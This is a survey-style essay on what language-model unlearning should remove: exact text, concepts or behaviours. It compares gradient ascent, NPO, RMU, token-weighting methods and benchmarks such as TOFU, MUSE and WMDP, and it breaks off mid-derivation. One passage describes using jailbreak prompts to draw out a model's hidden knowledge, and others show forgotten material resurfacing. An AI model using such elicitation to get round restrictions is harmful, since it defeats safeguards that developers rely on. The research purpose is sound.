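# What language-model unlearning should remove: sentences, concepts or behaviours

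## What unlearning is and why it needs a target

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. It learns to do this from a large body of writing and stores what it learns in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of what it learns is unwelcome, such as a private person's address or whole paragraphs of a copyrighted novel. Unlearning means changing the trained model so that it no longer stores a chosen target or no longer shows it in its outputs.

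A language model doesn't store its training examples as separate files, so nobody can locate one in the parameters and cut it out, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. So anyone who wants a model to unlearn something first has to specify what to remove in a form an algorithm can use. Researchers disagree about whether the specification should describe a piece of text, a concept or a behaviour.

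### From a person's records to a model's abilities

The idea is older than language models. More than two decades ago, Cauwenberghs and Poggio studied it for support vector machines, a kind of classifier, under the name "decremental learning". The later push came from Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018 and gives people a right, with exceptions, to make companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take the article to cover models trained on the data as well, though Bogen and colleagues call that reading very much up for debate. If it is right, a single request could force a company to discard an entire model, even though most of the training data came from other people.

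Researchers therefore looked for ways to remove one person's influence and keep the rest. SISA training, from 2021, splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so a deletion request requires retraining only the sub-model that used the record. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge such schemes rarely practical for today's language models because developers must plan for them before training and need much more storage.

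At that stage the target hardly needed discussing, because a person's record was a row in a dataset and the classifier chose its outputs from a short fixed list. A language model can produce nearly any text, so developers began to worry about what it might write as well as about its training data. Early work on language models still aimed at particular strings. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) targets token sequences that an attacker might extract. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove knowledge of the whole Harry Potter world from one of Meta's models.

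Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, targeted whole fields of hazardous knowledge rather than particular documents or data that individuals had asked to have deleted. Their benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. An unlearning method does well if the model gets these wrong while its scores on general tests stay about the same. *LACUNA* (2026), following a 2024 definition by Yao and colleagues, describes the whole task in terms of how a model responds to prompts, without mentioning training data as the thing to delete.

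### Request, forget set, update, test

Nearly all of this work follows the same four steps.

1. Someone makes a request, usually in ordinary words.
2. Someone turns the request into a forget set, the examples that tell the algorithm what to forget. A retain set of examples that should survive normally goes with it.
3. An algorithm updates the model using both sets.
4. Someone tests whether the target has gone and whether everything else is still there.

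Most of the interpretation happens in the second step. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers and sorted the requests into two types. Some concern specific text sequences. Others concern an entity, which may be a person, a book, or something abstract such as a bias or a capability. Researchers usually convert an entity request into a text request by collecting or generating samples about the entity. The algorithm works from those samples alone, and a page of a novel looks the same in the forget set whether the request was to remove its wording or the entire fictional world.

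If a test repeats the same questions used in the unlearning update, a good result may mean that the model has lost a fact, or only that it has lost one way of answering one question. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, splits the forget set and the retain set each into a training part and a test part, and notes that earlier work often trained on the whole of each set.

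### The objective, and five algorithms

The update usually solves some version of a single optimisation problem. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\,\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\;+\;\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\,\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, which the algorithm can adjust. *D_f* is the forget set and *D_r* is the retain set. Each example pairs an input *x* with a response *y*, and 𝔼 is an average over the examples in a set. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model becomes less likely to produce *y* after *x*. The retain loss ℓ_r falls as the model predicts the retained responses better. It is usually −log π_θ(*y*|*x*), where π_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives to *y* after *x*. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much retaining matters relative to forgetting. At λ = 0 the second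 term vanishes, so nothing in the objective protects the model's other knowledge.

Five algorithms recur in the results that later sections discuss. They differ mainly in the forget loss.

Ordinary training lowers −log π_θ(*y*|*x*), and gradient ascent reverses this by raising it on the forget set. This quantity has no upper limit, so the updates keep changing the model long after it has lost the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its outputs turned to gibberish, which they named "catastrophic collapse".

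Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is their remedy, and amounts to gradient ascent with a brake. It multiplies each example's push by the weight

$$w=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}}$$

where π_ref is the probability under the original model and β is a positive constant. The weight starts at 1, when the two models are identical, and shrinks towards zero as the unwanted response becomes improbable. Zhang and colleagues show mathematically that the slide towards collapse is exponentially slower than with gradient ascent.

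SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model. Fan and colleagues argue that this comparison directs too much of the unlearning at responses the original model had barely learned and too little at those it had strongly memorised. Their loss instead uses the log-probability of the response divided by its length in tokens.

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *UNDIAL* that NPO only postpones the collapse, because nothing defines where the update should stop. They take the original model's logits (its raw scores for each possible next token), subtract a constant from the unwanted token's score, convert the result into probabilities, and train the model to match them. These probabilities are a fixed target, so training converges on them.

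RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) computes its loss from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the model, rather than from its output probabilities. It comes from the WMDP paper, which at first called it CUT. When the model reads text from the forget set, RMU pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a fixed random vector, so the later layers receive little usable information about the forget topic. RMU also keeps the activations for text from the retain set close to their original values. Both losses are squared distances (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*).

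### What counts as success

The traditional standard is the retraining reference, a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Zhang and colleagues use this standard to define the goal of unlearning, which is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set.

Building that reference for a large model takes more compute than almost anyone has. Pretraining the Llama 2 model that Eldan and Russinovich worked on took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while their unlearning took about one. Qiu and colleagues note that outsiders also tend to lack the training data. Benchmarks avoid these problems by working at a smaller scale. TOFU consists of biographies of 200 fictional authors. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all 200 and another on, for example, 190 of them, and the second copy serves as the reference. "Forget quality" on TOFU is the p-value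 of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with this reference, and a value near 1 means the test detects no difference between them.

With 5% of the authors in the forget set, Fan and colleagues measured a forget quality of about two billionths for gradient ascent, 0.79 for NPO and 0.99 for SimNPO. The model's score for general usefulness was 0.62 before unlearning, zero after gradient ascent, 0.57 after NPO and 0.58 after SimNPO.

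A model retrained without the forget set can still reproduce some of the missing text and answer some questions about it. MUSE, a benchmark by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), uses real news articles and books. It scores a model from 0 to 100 on how closely its continuations match the original text, and scores its answers to questions about the content in the same way. On the news articles, Fan and colleagues report that the original model scored 58.29 on continuations and 62.93 on questions, while the retrained model still scored 20.75 and 33.32, presumably because some sentences are guessable and other articles cover the same events. Gradient ascent drove both scores to zero, but it also reduced the score on retained articles from 54.31 to zero. Removing every trace of the data is therefore a different aim from matching a model that never had it, and can be more destructive. *What Should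 Remain After Forgetting?* (November 2026) still includes a retrained model among its comparisons on TOFU and MUSE.

Bogen and colleagues treat removal and suppression as different goals. Removal means eliminating the influence of chosen training data on the model's parameters. Retraining from scratch without that data achieves this, because the data never influences the new parameters. Suppression means making chosen content less likely in the outputs, whether or not the model still stores it. Further training can do this, as can a filter that checks each output without changing the model.

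It is less clear which algorithms remove information and which suppress it. *SoK* (2025), a survey, sorts methods by intention and counts gradient ascent as removal because it is meant to change the parameters. Bogen and colleagues look for guarantees, and gradient ascent offers none about the influence of the training data, so by their criterion it is suppression. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers by steering features inside the network to try to recover the "forgotten" class. For most of the methods, much of the information returned. This is only indirect evidence about language models, but it is a good reason not to infer removal from a model's outputs alone.

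### "Forget Harry Potter", written three ways

All of these methods need a forget set, and a request in ordinary words does not determine one. "Forget Harry Potter", for example, has at least three readings.

On the first, the target is the passages of J. K. Rowling's books. The forget set is the text of the novels and nothing else. To test the result, someone gives the model the opening of a passage and compares its continuation with the real one. Lee and colleagues run a test of this kind, and their retain set consists of articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki, which they regard as knowledge that should survive. A model that has unlearned the books should still be able to tell a user which spell opens things. (Their benchmark does not stop at wording, though, since it also asks questions about what happens in the books.)

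On the second reading, the target is everything the model knows about the fictional world, wherever it learned it, so the forget set needs more than the novels. Eldan and Russinovich combined 2.1 million tokens of the books with a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and wiki-like entries. Their forget set therefore included the sort of text that MUSE protects. They tested the model with 300 prompts designed to draw out familiarity with the stories. Some only hinted at them, such as a request for a tale about a mistreated boy who sleeps in a cupboard under the stairs. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, but the model still named Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model also readily explained who Harry Potter was when asked in Russian.

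Those leaks matter only on the second reading, because none of them reproduces a line of Rowling's prose. Eldan and Russinovich do not use one reading consistently. They say they aim to imitate a model retrained without the target text, and they count forgetting the Wikipedia article about the books as an unwanted side effect, even though they put wiki-like entries in the forget set.

On the third reading, the target is the model's tendency to reproduce the text when people ask for it. In *LACUNA*'s format, the forget set is a list of prompts paired with unwanted outputs. The prompts might be requests for the full first chapter or for the lines that follow a quotation, each paired with Rowling's text. The retain set pairs harmless prompts, such as requests for plot summaries or questions about the characters, with good answers. The tester checks that the outputs on the forget-set prompts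 have changed substantially, for which a polite refusal is enough. The tester also checks that the change carries over to paraphrased prompts the algorithm never used, and that the harmless answers have stayed much the same.

The same observation can therefore count as a success or a failure, depending on the reading:

| What the tester finds | Target: the passages | Target: the fictional world | Target: reciting the text |
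|---|---|---|---|
| The model continues a page word for word | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| It can name Harry's two best friends | As it should be | Failure | As it should be |
| It no longer knows who Harry's friends are | Over-forgetting | Success | Over-forgetting |
| It declines to recite, but still gives the exact text a very high probability | Failure | Failure | Success |

Retraining does not clarify a vague request, because the right retrained model to compare against also depends on how the request is read. To remove the passages, the developer would retrain without the novels and any copies of them. To remove the fictional world, the developer would also have to leave out the reviews, fan sites and film coverage, and finding all of it is hard. If the aim is only to stop the model reciting the text, a retrained model is a poor standard for success. It would lack the text altogether,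 but a model that has the text and reliably declines to recite it already does what the request asked.

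## The view that the target is a piece of text

A text is easier to specify than a concept or a behaviour. Whoever makes the request can hand over a copy, and the developer can find every place it occurs in the training data. An outside auditor can then give the model the opening words and compare its continuation with the original, without anyone having to agree on what the text means.

A text also comes with a retraining reference. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, write *D* for the training data, *D_f* for the texts to forget and 𝒜 for the training procedure. The original model is 𝒜(*D*), and the reference is

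$$\mathcal{M}_r=\mathcal{A}(D\setminus D_f),\qquad D_f\subseteq D$$

The subtraction works only because *D_f* is part of *D*. A concept or a behaviour is not an item in a dataset, so a developer who wants to retrain without one must first decide which texts to leave out. Defenders of the text view can fairly point out that people who hold the other views also need a list of texts whenever they want a retrained model for comparison.

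### Forgetting a known sequence

Joel Jang and colleagues took this view in its plainest form in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They believed they were the first to try to make a language model unlearn a specific sequence of tokens. They used models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters and a public collection of 15,000 training passages, each 200 tokens long, that attackers can extract fairly easily. To make a model unlearn the chosen passages, they applied gradient ascent to them.

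Their test for "forgotten" needs no retrained model. It combines two scores, and the main one is the extraction likelihood:

$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x)=\frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n}\mathrm{overlap}_n\big(f_\theta(x_{<t}),\,x_{\ge t}\big)$$

Here *T* is the length of the passage, *f_θ*(*x*_{<t}) is the text the model generates from the tokens before position *t*, and *x*_{≥t} is the passage's actual continuation. The overlap is the share of *n*-token runs in the model's output that also occur in the actual continuation, with *n* set to 10. The other score is the share of positions at which the model's top prediction is the correct next token. A passage counts as forgotten when both scores are no higher than the average for text the model was not trained on.

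This test is a sensible, low-compute substitute for retraining because it checks whether the model now treats the passage as new. But it checks only wording, so a model that could still give someone's address in a differently worded sentence would pass.

Jang's team found that forgetting many passages at once damaged the model, while forgetting them in successive small batches did much less harm. How hard a passage was to forget also depended on the kind of text, such as code, licences or Wikipedia articles. They claimed strong privacy protection only where the developer knows beforehand which passages are vulnerable, which is a significant limitation.

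### What TOFU and MUSE measure

TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, is an ideal case for the text view. It has 20 question-and-answer pairs for each author, and the usual tasks are to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. GPT-4 invented the authors, so no other text mentioned them when the benchmark appeared. Deleting the text is therefore equivalent to deleting the knowledge, which is rarely true for a real person.

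Even so, the benchmark's reliance on fixed templates for its pairs is a problem. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 critique by Thaker and colleagues, who found that models could still answer paraphrased questions after unlearning.

It is also easy to read too much into the headline score. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) treats a forget quality above 0.05 as a pass, because the statistical test then finds no significant difference between the unlearned model and the retrained one. But the test can miss real differences when there is little data. A small Llama model that had unlearned nothing got a p-value of about 0.001 on the 1% task, which has only 40 questions, and about 10⁻²¹ on the 10% task, which has 400. It isn't surprising, then, that most methods pass the 1% task.

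On MUSE, the scores for wording and for facts come apart. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, report these scores out of 100:

| Model | Continues the forgotten text | Answers questions about it | Answers questions about retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, original | 99.70 | 45.87 | 69.40 |
| Harry Potter, retrained without the novels | 13.88 | 30.13 | 69.04 |
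| Harry Potter, SimNPO with a retain loss | 0.00 | 1.62 | 52.69 |
| News, original | 56.26 | 63.66 | 54.63 |
| News, retrained without the articles | 19.83 | 31.73 | 55.25 |
| News, NPO with a retain loss | 0.00 | 45.02 | 42.37 |

A model retrained without the novels loses most of its ability to recite them but still scores about two thirds as high on questions about them. After NPO, the news model cannot continue any of the articles, but it answers questions about them better than a model that was never trained on them, a difference that a recitation test alone would not have detected.

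SimNPO makes the opposite error on the novels, removing too much by the retraining standard. Its question score is 1.62, far below the retrained model's 30.13. Yet Zhou's team and Xu's team both count a lower score on these questions as better. Anyone who ranks methods that way has switched, perhaps without noticing, from removing a text to removing what the text was about.

### Adding every rewording

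Xu and colleagues make that move openly. Their *real* forget set contains only texts that occur in the training data. Their *ideal* forget set adds the rewordings:

$$D_f^{\mathrm{ideal}}=D_f^{\mathrm{real}}\cup\{x'\notin D\mid x'\sim x\ \text{for some}\ x\in D_f^{\mathrm{real}}\}$$

The sign ∼ means that two texts carry the same information. The definition covers two sizes of request. Instance-level forgetting concerns a specific statement *q*, such as "Ron is 16 years old", and the real forget set is every exact copy of it, {*x* ∈ *D* | *x* = *q*}. Domain-level forgetting concerns a whole subject, such as Harry Potter. A function φ assigns each text to a domain, and the real forget set is every training text that φ assigns to the chosen domain.

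Since nobody can write out the ideal set, the team built a tool called BiForget to approximate it. The model undergoing unlearning generates its own forget set, on the theory that its output best matches what it has learned. For a single statement, BiForget prompts the model to rephrase it. For a domain, it first has the model list characters and concepts, then prompts it with questions about each until new answers stop adding variety. Next, it tries to draw out deeper knowledge with 1,000 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a model's restrictions. It also has the model generate 1,000 question-and-answer pairs and keeps those to which the model gives a suspiciously high probability.

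The results are good in places. The Harry Potter set is about half the size of the novels. When Xu's team used it with gradient ascent and a penalty for drifting from the original model, the score on retained knowledge was 20.71, against 11.98 with the novels as the forget set, and recitation fell about equally. (The retrained model scores 74.5, so most of the retained knowledge was still lost.)

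For biosecurity, RMU with BiForget's data cut accuracy on hazardous questions from 71.09% to 26.54%. That was slightly lower than with the benchmark's official data, and it did less harm to general knowledge. For cybersecurity, the official data worked better. Xu's team attribute this to the model's limited knowledge of the field, a problem to be expected when the data comes from the model itself.

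On TOFU, a method called OBLIVIATE gained the most, with its forget quality on the 1% task rising from 0.08 to 0.92. The other four methods gained between 0.02 and 0.13. OBLIVIATE's large gain came on the task with the fewest questions, and on the 10% task its score rose only from 0.81 to 0.82.

### Still a text, or a meaning?

Text loses most of its appeal as a target once the target includes every rewording of a sentence. Nobody can list all the rewordings or find them all in a dataset, and an auditor has to judge whether two sentences carry the same information instead of comparing strings. Xu and colleagues loosen this standard further by counting logical entailments as well as paraphrases. "Ron is 16" entails that Ron is a teenager, but not the other way round, so it is unclear whether a request to forget Ron's age also covers his being a teenager.

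Retraining also can't serve as the reference for the ideal set, since a developer cannot delete a sentence that isn't in the corpus. Xu's team accept this. They call the ideal set a conceptual extension and keep retraining without the real set as the most feasible standard.

The formula also has a gap when the target is a single statement. Suppose the corpus contains "Ron is 16 years old" and, on another page, "Ron, who is sixteen". The second is not an exact copy of the first, so it falls outside the real set. But it occurs in the corpus, so the formula also excludes it from the ideal set. A model retrained without the real set would still learn Ron's age from it. Xu's team say that unlearning should target the underlying information, so they presumably want such text removed, but that requires selecting training texts by their meaning.

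Their measure of relevance also suggests that the target is not the text itself. It is the distance between the phrase "Harry Potter" and the centre of a forget set's most typical samples, all represented numerically. A smaller distance means greater relevance, and BiForget's synthetic set is at 14.94 while the novels are at 36.44. If the target were the text of the novels, no forget set could be more relevant than the novels.

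A defender of the text view can answer that people call a translation the same book, and that a reworded sentence still derives from an identifiable sentence. This seems right, but for single statements the enlarged target is a meaning, though only what one statement says rather than everything a model knows about Ron. A requester can still list the original statements, but the mechanical check and the retraining standard no longer apply. Indirect questions, which lead to a fact by inference, make the boundary even harder to draw.

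### One sentence, token by token

Other researchers object that forgetting a whole sentence removes too much. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every token in a forget example, and most of those tokens are ordinary language that the model needs elsewhere. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with a TOFU question about the genre in which the Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim mostly wrote. The answer is "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired." Only the last two words add information that was not in the question.

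The remedy starts from the fact that the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. Each term can therefore have its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_f=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

With every weight ω_i equal to 1, minimising this is plain gradient ascent. Koh's method, entropy-guided token weighting (ETW), sets the weights by the model's uncertainty at each position. The entropy *H_i* is near zero when the model is almost sure of the next token, and it grows as the model spreads its probability over more alternatives. The weight is

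$$\omega_i=\frac{n\,H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}H_j}$$

so the weights always add up to *n*. The table applies this to the example, treating each word as one token. The entropies are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Words | Why the model expects them | Entropy of each | Weight of each, gradient ascent | Weight of each, ETW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim | The question has just named her | 0.05 | 1 | 0.4 |
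| predominantly wrote in the genre of | Grammar, and the question asks for a genre | 0.05 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Love | Only the forget set supplies it | 0.8 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Inspired | It completes the name | 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The two informative words receive 2 of the 12 units of weight under gradient ascent and 8 of the 12 under ETW.

A model may predict an answer it has memorised with low entropy. Before unlearning, Koh's smallest model gave the informative tokens an average probability of about 0.95, so ETW relies on the little uncertainty that remains. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, acknowledge this problem and use entropy only as a secondary signal. Their main signal is how much each answer token's probability changes when they hide the nouns in the question. The probability of "Love" should change a lot once the question no longer identifies the person. So, presumably, should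 that of "Aysha", which the model can no longer copy from the question. By default, they apply the forget loss to the top 20% of tokens.

Another way to locate the fact in the text is to compare two models' predictions. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, train one assistant model on all the data and another on only the retained data. Both models would give "of" a high probability after "genre", but only the first was trained on text that would make "Love" likely. The method marks a token for forgetting when the gap between the two predictions is large enough. It also marks the two tokens on either side, to include whole phrases, which would bring "genre of" back into the target.

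Zhou and colleagues identify unwanted words either by asking ChatGPT or by hiding each word in turn and having a small language model predict it. In the second method, they treat correctly predicted words as general and the rest as unwanted.

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define the distinction by its cost to the rest of the model. For a token *i*, the cost is

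$$\kappa_i=\min_\theta\big[R(\theta)-R^{*}+\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_{\min}\big]$$

where *R*(θ) is the loss on the retain set, *R*\* is the lowest value that loss can reach, ℓ_i is the forget loss on the token, and ℓ_min is the lowest value any token's forget loss can reach. A low κ_i means that some version of the model forgets the token and still performs almost perfectly on the retain set. A word such as "of" has a high cost because retained answers need it too.

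Computing κ_i directly would take a separate optimisation for every token. Their method, ATWU, instead trains a simple scorer on the model's internal representations, alternating between updates to the scorer and the model. They prove that an idealised version identifies exactly the informative tokens, provided that the κ_i values of these tokens are cleanly separated from those of the rest and that the developer knows how many informative tokens there are. Natural language may satisfy the first condition only roughly. The definition also makes the target depend on the retain set, so the words to forget in a given sentence could differ between projects.

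### How much selection helps

On TOFU's 10% task with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, Koh and colleagues measured a forget quality of about 0.002 for gradient ascent, 0.09 for NPO and 0.32 for ETW. The methods reduced general usefulness by 4.3%, 6.6% and 3.5%, respectively. After ETW, the average probability of the informative tokens was 0.415, the same as in the retrained model. But with a seven-billion-parameter model, ETW's forget quality was 0.01, below the threshold Koh and colleagues had set, while NPO reached 0.47 but lost more general usefulness.

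Wu and Zhou report larger gains for plain gradient ascent. They scored how much of the stored answers someone could still extract from a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. Restricting the update to the selected tokens lowered this score from 0.163 to 0.072 on forgotten material and raised it from 0.418 to 0.630 on retained material. Both scores were above 0.8 before unlearning. Wu and Zhou did not test whether the facts return after further training, and they note that their noun-based method may miss facts carried by pronouns.

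Wan and colleagues' gain on news articles is modest. The model scored 0.17 on retained knowledge after gradient ascent with a retain loss and 0.20 after their better variant, compared with 0.55 for the original model.

Choosing the right tokens does not by itself keep the model useful. When Zhou and colleagues applied NPO to the words that ChatGPT had marked as unwanted, the model still lost 74% of its usefulness on TOFU's 5% task. They had to add a loss that trains the model on the general words and also replace NPO's forget loss.

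Yüce and colleagues tested the point more directly. They treated labels that Zhou's team had obtained from a language model as the correct list of informative tokens. They had another language model grade answers to several rewordings of each question and counted the worst case. Their score is the percentage reduction on forgotten material minus the percentage loss on retained material. Plain gradient ascent with these labels scored 39.5. A method with no information about which tokens matter scored 41.5, because it used a forget loss with a floor, *p*^β log *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. This loss reaches its minimum at *p* = e^{−1/β}, so training stops lowering the token's probability there. The labels with that loss scored 86.2, and ATWU scored 78.1 without any labels.

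ETW scored only 39.4 on this test, with the same model size and TOFU task on which its token probabilities had matched those of a retrained model. The two findings are compatible, because Koh's team measured probabilities in the original wording and Yüce's team looked for the worst rewording. Similarly, a method that selects nouns nearly tied with ATWU on a measure based on the original wording (0.712 against 0.717), but scored 35.4 on the rewordings. Selecting tokens makes the update more precise, but researchers still have to decide whether the target is a wording or a meaning.

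Unlearning should leave a model able to write "Love Inspired" in other contexts and lower only the high probability of those words after a question about this author. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the target as a "knowledge association", which is no longer a text in the ordinary sense. It is the model's probability distribution at the point where the fact would begin, such as the position of "Carrie" in an answer about Stephen King's first novel. The paper's method penalises the tokens that state the fact and rewards the tokens of a refusal. On RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, it lowered the score for recalling the targets from 76.9 to 22.6, but the score on neighbouring knowledge also fell, from 87.6 to 71.1.

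Token selection works better for facts than for prose. A novelist who objects when a model recites her page is objecting to its use of mostly ordinary words in a particular order. Forgetting selected words can still stop the recitation, because each continuation depends on the words before it. With a retain loss added, the method of Zhou and colleagues cut the recitation score for the Harry Potter novels from 99.70 to 0.29. It also cut the score on questions about the story to 3.02, a tenth of the retrained model's score, so the model lost knowledge it could have kept if the request had covered only the wording.

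## The view that the target is a concept

Many people want a model to forget a person, an event or a whole subject, regardless of which text it learned from. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, argue that unlearning should accept such requests without requiring specific text. A model's information about a person comes from many documents, and "it is often unclear which training examples are responsible for a given concept". Developers may also no longer have the training data, so they can't use a method that needs a list of sentences.

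Much of this work is called entity-level unlearning, a task that *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of making a model stop reproducing any information about Jackie Chan, "regardless of phrasing". According to *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), this matches the requests people make, but many methods still target only the listed examples. *FAME* (2025) points out, however, that a person may want a model to forget only their contact details or employment history.

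Listing facts about a person is a poor way to specify everything a model should forget about them, as Kim, Lee and colleagues showed in *Confess What You Know* (2026). They trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 fictional TOFU authors, then used gradient ascent to make it forget five of the ten. The average probability of the right answer fell from 0.995 to 0.312 for those five. For the five omitted facts, it fell only to 0.624, about as far as for authors outside the request (0.658), so the omitted facts suffered only the general damage from unlearning. When the request also included five facts per author that the model had never learned, the figure for the other authors dropped to 0.412. Requesters can easily omit facts a model has memorised or include ones it hasn't, because they can't see what it has memorised.

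### A concept as a set of facts

One remedy is to ask the model what it knows. Yamashita's team do this with knowledge triplets, which are facts in the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). They define a concept as an entity together with its directly associated facts. Formally, it is the set *U* of triplets in which the target entity is either the subject or the object. Their requirement, which they call Concept Unlearning, is

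$$\forall x\in\mathcal{V}^{*},\ \forall (s,r,o)\in U:\quad (s,r,o)\notin g(x)\;\Rightarrow\;(s,r,o)\notin g\big(\mathrm{Concat}\{x,\mathrm{LLM}(x)\}\big)$$

Here *x* is any prompt, LLM(*x*) is the model's answer, and *g* is a function (which can be another language model) that extracts the triplets from a text. If the prompt doesn't already state a fact about the target, the prompt and answer together must not state it either. Suppose someone asks "Who defeated Voldemort?" and the model answers "Harry Potter". The answer alone states no fact, but the question and answer together do, so the model has failed. The model may still repeat what the user has told it, for example by summarising a news article about the person, provided it adds nothing about them.

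No training text appears in this condition, whereas Xu and colleagues' domain-level forgetting starts by sorting training texts into domains.

Nobody can check every possible prompt, so Yamashita's team test two kinds of prompt. *Node unlearning* means the model doesn't produce the target's name when a prompt gives facts about the target. *Edge unlearning* means the model doesn't produce the fact when a prompt gives the name and the relation, as in "Harry Potter studied at …".

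The algorithm alternates between two losses, both built from the model's own statements:

$$\mathcal{L}_1=\log p_\theta(X_{\mathrm{attr}}\mid X_{\mathrm{ent}}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_2=\log p_\theta(X_{\mathrm{sent}})$$

For the triplet loss ℒ₁, the model being unlearned lists triplets about the target. The original model checks whether each triplet is true and rewrites each true one as ten sentences. The algorithm splits each sentence after the target's name, so *X*_ent might be "Harry Potter" and *X*_attr "defeated Voldemort". Minimising ℒ₁ makes the second part less likely after the first. The algorithm repeats this procedure in every round, so facts the model still knows can come up again. For the sentence loss ℒ₂, the original model answers "Tell me about Harry Potter" once, at the start, and the algorithm makes those descriptions less likely. Each loss also has a version built on NPO.

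They tested this on 30 real people, using Wikipedia articles and facts from Wikidata. NodeAcc is the percentage of cases in which the model fills in the person's name when it is missing from the article. EdgeAcc is the percentage in which it fills in a missing fact. Both start at 100% because the team kept only the questions that the original model got right. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

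| Method | NodeAcc, target | EdgeAcc, target | NodeAcc, other people | EdgeAcc, other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the Wikipedia articles | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 12.4 |
| NPO on the Wikipedia articles | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.2 | 31.4 |
| Triplet loss only | 80.1 | 23.9 | 83.5 | 95.9 |
| Sentence loss only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 33.1 |
| Both losses | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 84.0 |

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the team recorded each result at the first checkpoint where both target scores had reached zero. The scores for other people are more informative, and they show a large gain over gradient ascent. But the team picked those people at random, so their scores show little about how unlearning affected the model's answers about the target's relatives or colleagues.

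The triplets that Mistral generated covered only 38% of the facts it knew about the targets, yet it lost the other 62% too. Forgetting spread beyond the listed facts, unlike in Kim's experiment. The sentence loss probably explains part of the difference, since it suppresses whole descriptions of a person. When the team prompted for one type of relation at a time, coverage rose to 88% and the fuller list reduced collateral damage, with EdgeAcc for other people rising from 84.0 to 89.1.

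The paper acknowledges that its definition excludes procedural knowledge, such as how to make a bomb. The definition also excludes anything more than one step from the target, including facts that can be deduced from other facts. But it can include more than a requester would expect. When the concept to unlearn was Jesus Christ, one of the generated triplets was that the Bible has been translated into over 600 languages. GPT-4 rated this 2 out of 5 for centrality to the concept, but the definition makes it as much a part of the target as his birth in Bethlehem.

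Kim and colleagues also build their forget set from triplets that the model supplies. They count a claim as memorised if the model gives it consistently, even if it is false, because users will still see it. This clearly departs from the text view, since the target may be a claim that no training document made. On TOFU's 10% task, gradient ascent with their forget set lowered the average probability of the right answer to 0.372 for forgotten authors and 0.621 for retained ones. With the benchmark's official forget set, the figures were 0.303 and 0.331. However, by the team's own diagnostic, 54% of the forget set built from the model's triplets concerned things the model had never learned.

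### A concept as whatever the model would recognise

Biosecurity is hard to write down as facts about an entity. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) use the model's own classifications to determine what belongs to a subject. A model edited with their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), should write fluent text that it "would not classify as demonstrating knowledge of the target concept".

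A language model has no separate classifier, but its next-token predictions imply one. Take two prefixes that act as labels: *c*₋, "written by an expert in bioweapons", and *c*₊, "written by a novice in bioweapons". Let *x*_{<t} be the text so far and *x_t* a possible next token. For either label *c*, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c\mid x_{<t},x_t)=\frac{P(x_t\mid c,x_{<t})\;P(c\mid x_{<t})}{P(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

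The left side is the probability that the text carries label *c* once the new token is in place. Dividing the novice version by the expert version cancels the denominator:

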